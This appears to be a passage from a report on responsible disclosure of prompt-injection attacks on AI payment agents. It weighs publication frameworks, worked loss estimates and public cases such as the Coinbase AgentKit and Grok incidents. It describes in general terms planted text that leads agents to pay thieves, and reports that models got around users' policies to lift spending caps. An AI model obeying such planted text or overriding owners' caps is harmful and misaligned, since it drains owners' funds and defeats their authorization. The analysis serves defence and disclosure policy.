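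Swire also thought that supporters of open-source software assumed too much about attackers. He said their argument requires outsiders to know everything relevant already, much as the strongest version of efficient-market theory holds that prices reflect even private information. The security specialist Adam Shostack replied on his blog, Shostack + Friends, that attackers only need to know enough to attack. A thief who can already empty a wallet gains little from reading about a second way to do it. But Shostack also distinguished public, restricted and underground markets for such information. A method that circulates underground may have reached only a few thieves, and publishing it would inform the rest.

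### Whether attackers would have found out anyway

In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, a model that writes text, for fear of misuse. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, where openness has a good reputation. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that those arguments depend on features of software that AI research may lack. Their framework comes down to four questions:

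- Would attackers get the knowledge without the publication, by finding it themselves or hearing it from each other?
- Can attackers and defenders each understand the knowledge and use it?
- Would defenders have known anyway, and how many more people would start working on a solution?
- Does an effective solution exist, and how easily does it reach everyone who needs it?

Publication most helps attackers of middling skill, because the most skilled would have found the method themselves and the least skilled can't use it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". A general attack pattern helps thieves who can write and refine their own injections. The text of a working injection extends the zone to almost anyone who can copy and paste.

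Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing or that earlier work already covers most of it, because if every researcher reasoned this way, everything would be published. They tell researchers to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. By that standard, Yang couldn't defend publishing AgentTrust's attack patterns on the grounds that a public catalogue already lists them. This rule seems too strict for old and widely available material, which researchers can no longer keep from thieves. It works better for new attacks on agents, which several teams may find within the same month.

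Shevlane and Dafoe compare software with locks to show how much the effects of publication depend on whether a solution is available. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. A software company, by contrast, can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically.

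An agent that pays a thief has both kinds of weakness. Its model tends to obey planted text, and this is like the lock's weakness because nobody knows how to remove it completely. The agent also lacks a payment cap, which is like an ordinary software flaw because a developer can add one in an afternoon. Publishing the missing cap therefore has most of the benefits of software disclosure, while publishing the wording that fooled the model has mostly the drawbacks of publishing the lock attack.

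Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will reduce security in a significant share of AI cases. They had in mind misuses such as faking an executive's voice on the telephone, which exploits people's trust in a familiar voice. Spending limits are much easier to change than that trust, so their conclusion may not hold for payments by AI agents.

But a spending cap works as an authorization check only if the agent can't raise or remove it. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten leading models got around users' policies to lift spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). A notice that tells owners to set a cap should therefore also tell them where to set it.

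### A head start for defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies the release of AI models, a problem similar in structure to the publication of flaws. In its game, a company has a new model that helps both attackers and defenders work on software flaws. The company can give the model to everyone, to nobody, or to defenders first. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and build an attack, or work backwards from the patch.

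When the researchers chose figures to represent Claude Mythos Preview and two flaws, the company did best by giving defenders the model 24 weeks early. Attacks were then about a fifth less frequent than when it released the model to everyone. Giving both sides a better model at the same time hardly helped defenders, because they had more steps to complete than attackers.

These numbers are rough because the researchers estimated each side's abilities by having a language model play five security experts, and chose the penalty for delay themselves. The game also ignores the possibility that a defender leaks the model to an attacker. Still, the basic reasoning applies well to a toolkit, where a fix passes through the same slow stages. It applies less well to an owner who can protect a wallet in a minute by lowering a cap, because that owner needs a warning more than a head start.

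Landolt and colleagues also describe a 2019 model by the economist T. J. Canann, in which disclosing a flaw helps only if attacks are cheap enough that attackers would strike with or without disclosure, and if enough users still install the patch.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a group of agents holds $1 million in wallets, and someone discovers a way to rob them. The expected loss over 12 weeks is

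V × (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + p₁₂u₁₂)

where V is the value exposed, p is the chance that a thief empties an unprotected wallet in a given week, and u is the share of the money that is still unprotected that week. All the inputs here are invented, so only the comparisons between the results matter:

| Discoverer's choice | Weekly chance of theft | Unprotected share | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1% | 90% throughout | $108,000 |
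| Publication, toolkit | 5% | 90% in week 1, 50% in weeks 2 to 4, 10% after | $160,000 |
| Publication, hosted service | 5% | 90% in week 1, 2% after | $56,000 |
| Private report, hosted service | 1% | 90% in week 1, 2% after | $11,200 |

Publishing with the toolkit costs $45,000 in the first week, $25,000 in each of the next three and $5,000 in each of the last eight, while silence costs $9,000 every week. Publication therefore does most of its harm early, and its benefits build up later.

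Fairly small changes would make publication the better choice for the toolkit. Publication would cost less than silence if it raised the weekly chance of theft to less than about 3.4%, rather than to 5%. It would also cost less if thieves already knew enough to make the weekly chance 1.5% under silence, because silence would then cost $162,000. If 90% of the money were safe after one week, publication would cost $100,000. Even with the original inputs, the two choices cost the same after 25 weeks, and publication is cheaper from then on.

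The calculation assumes that attacks continue at the same rate, but Mitra and Ransbotham found that attacks ended sooner after full disclosure. If the weekly chance fell back to 1% after the fourth week, publishing the toolkit would cost $128,000, still more than staying silent would.

For the hosted service, the result depends mostly on how quickly the company repairs the flaw. Publication costs $100,000 if the repair takes two weeks and $144,000 if it takes three, which is more than silence costs. If the company never repairs the flaw and no user finds other protection, the loss reaches $540,000. If the repair takes one week, publication would have to raise the weekly chance of theft to almost 10% before silence became cheaper.

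The private report costs least because the company repairs the flaw before other thieves hear of it. If the company ignores the report, the loss is $108,000, the same as if no one had reported the flaw. If publication would certainly lead to a repair within a week, a private report with no deadline is better only when the company has at least a 54% chance of acting on it that quickly.

A deadline reduces that risk. If the discoverer publishes after four weeks without a repair, an ignored report costs $88,000, and a private report is the better choice if the company is at least 42% likely to act. A 90-day deadline would end just after the 12 weeks, so an ignored report would cost as much as silence. But publication hasn't visibly led to a repair at Coinbase or xAI. A discoverer who expects the same from another vendor should give more weight to whether users can protect themselves.

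Reversible payments lower all these losses without changing their ranking. If card companies recovered half of the stolen money, every figure in the table would halve. The choice between silence and publication would still depend on how many more thieves learn of the attack and how quickly owners protect themselves.

### The cases side by side

The public cases differ on most of the points that decide the calculation:

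| Case | Item published | Place of repair | Prior knowledge among attackers | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the DRB tokens | Pattern and cause, with the repair | Hosted service | At least one thief had used it | Final, though about 80% came back |
| Bankr's 14 wallets | Notice | Unknown | At least one thief had used it | Probably final; Bankr promised refunds |
| Coinbase AgentKit | Notice, pattern and working text | Toolkit | Visible in public code; no known theft | Final |
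| Grok data leak | Notice and detailed pattern | Hosted service | No known use | No payment, but the leak is permanent |
| Planted payment pages | Indicators, pattern and images of the text | Agents' settings and models | Scammers were using it | Card payments often reversible, Ether transfers final |
| Gordon AI's fraud detectors | Detection logic and a list of frauds | Each operator's own copy | Mostly old card frauds | Depends on the payment method |
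| APort Vault | Payment rules and players' messages | Authorization check | Players knew the main rules | Simulated money |

Bankr's explanation of the DRB theft was the easiest publication to justify, because a thief already had the method and the company had blocked it. The Grok data leak was nearly the opposite, with no known attacker and no announced fix. Users could not fix the problem themselves, so they needed a warning but not a detailed description of the technique.

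The AgentKit case is harder to judge. As in the $160,000 example, payments are final and developers update toolkits slowly. But the weakness was visible in public code, so the notice may have raised the chance of theft only slightly. That doesn't justify publishing the working attack text, which attackers couldn't have gotten by reading the code.

The column on prior knowledge is the least reliable, because "no known use" can mean either that nobody has the method or that victims haven't noticed the attacks. A discoverer deciding whether to publish usually has to guess which is true, even though in the worked example, raising the weekly chance from 1% to 1.5% can reverse the answer.

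### Notices and attack patterns

A notice that names the product and the missing control is enough for most owners to protect themselves. Suppose, in the toolkit example, that a notice raised the weekly chance of theft to only 2% and that owners responded as quickly as they would to full details. The loss would be $64,000, well below the loss if nothing were published.

The main danger of a notice is that skilled thieves can learn from it where to look. Heldt and colleagues found that AI agents could usually reproduce a software fault from a crash report, so even a brief hint may save an attacker much work. Some owners also can't respond to a notice. These are good reasons to give a hosted service a week or two to make the repair before a notice is published. They are weaker reasons to keep quiet about a toolkit, because its users have to act for themselves and can't until someone tells them.

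Publishing an attack pattern can help developers whose products the notice doesn't name, as Bankr's account of its lost safeguard could. But if the pattern is detailed, a thief may need to do little more work to use it.

How much detail to include matters more than whether to publish. A developer who reads that "the agent treats another chatbot's public replies as its owner's orders" knows what to check. Explaining how the attacker hid the request helps the developer little more, and it saves a thief some experimenting. The one-sentence description is worth publishing once the embargo ends, or sooner if thieves are already using the attack. Details of how the request was hidden should go only to the vendor and to people building defences against the attack.

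### Working attack texts

Supporters of publishing working attack texts can point out that vendors have a record of dismissing general warnings, and that outsiders can't check a claimed fix without an attack text to try against it. Bargury also thinks new attack texts are easy to find.

If he is right that examples are easy to find, though, defenders can find their own. If he is wrong, publication may save weeks of work for any thief who can copy a text. Publication therefore offers little in either case, and it could do serious harm if he is wrong.

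Testing a repair doesn't require publishing the attack text either, since the discoverer can send it privately to the vendor and to other researchers who explain why they need it. An exception to withholding the text might be when it no longer works anywhere, perhaps because the service has closed. That is hard to establish for a prompt injection, since the same words may work on another company's agent.

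### Detection logic

*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) offers a new argument for openness, based on a model of hackers who choose which systems to search for flaws. Honest hackers report what they find, while malicious ones exploit or sell it, usually for much more money. Closed systems are harder to examine than open ones, so they attract mainly the hackers who expect the largest rewards, usually the malicious ones.

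Suppose that studying a secret detector takes $5,000 worth of work, and that a thief and a researcher would each have an even chance of finding a flaw first. The thief could steal $50,000 with the flaw, while the researcher would receive a $2,000 bounty. The thief expects to gain $25,000, so the work is worth doing. The researcher expects only $1,000 and doesn't look. If the detector were public and cost nothing to study, both would look. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a malicious one is more likely to find the first flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

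The proof's assumptions only partly fit agents' wallets. As it assumes, thieves do gain far more from a wallet than most bounties pay. But the model counts a discovery by an honest researcher as a success because a fix can follow, and it doesn't include the work of fixing. If a researcher finds a wording that gets past an injection detector, the developer may be able to block it while thousands of other wordings still work.

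Shevlane and Dafoe give a reason to keep detectors private. The makers of Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, also built a detector for its output. When they used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the remaining articles were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many of them. A thief with a copy of an injection detector could filter attack texts in the same way.

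A compromise is to publish the method and keep the settings private. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post replying to Swire, explains that Kerckhoffs's principle allows secrets but recommends ones that are easy to change and hard to guess. The private thresholds in Srivastava and Paul's detectors are easy to change but not hard to guess. Still, an operator who changes them regularly follows Swire's suggestion for the pits, which was to fill in old ones and dig new ones between attacks.

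A company that keeps its whole detector secret may have motives besides security. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* describes later work by Swire that separates the security reasons for secrecy from the competitive ones. Zscaler's customers pay for rules that its rivals don't have, so its decision to withhold a rule is weak evidence that publishing it would be dangerous.

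On balance, publishing the method is reasonable once an authorization check limits how much an attacker can steal. If the detector is the only protection for a large sum, the developer should add an authorization check before publication.

### Indicators

Agent owners can use published indicators within minutes, and scammers learn almost nothing from the addresses of their own pages. But publication also warns scammers that they have been discovered, shows imitators where to find the planted text, and can get harmless sites blocked.

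Someone who finds such a page can avoid much of this harm by contacting the processor and the web host a few days before publishing. Each entry on the list should give the date and what the page tries to make an agent do, so that a company can block a demand for $5,000 without also blocking a blogger's protest. It should also name someone who can correct mistakes, because otherwise the owner of a harmless site may have no way to get it removed.
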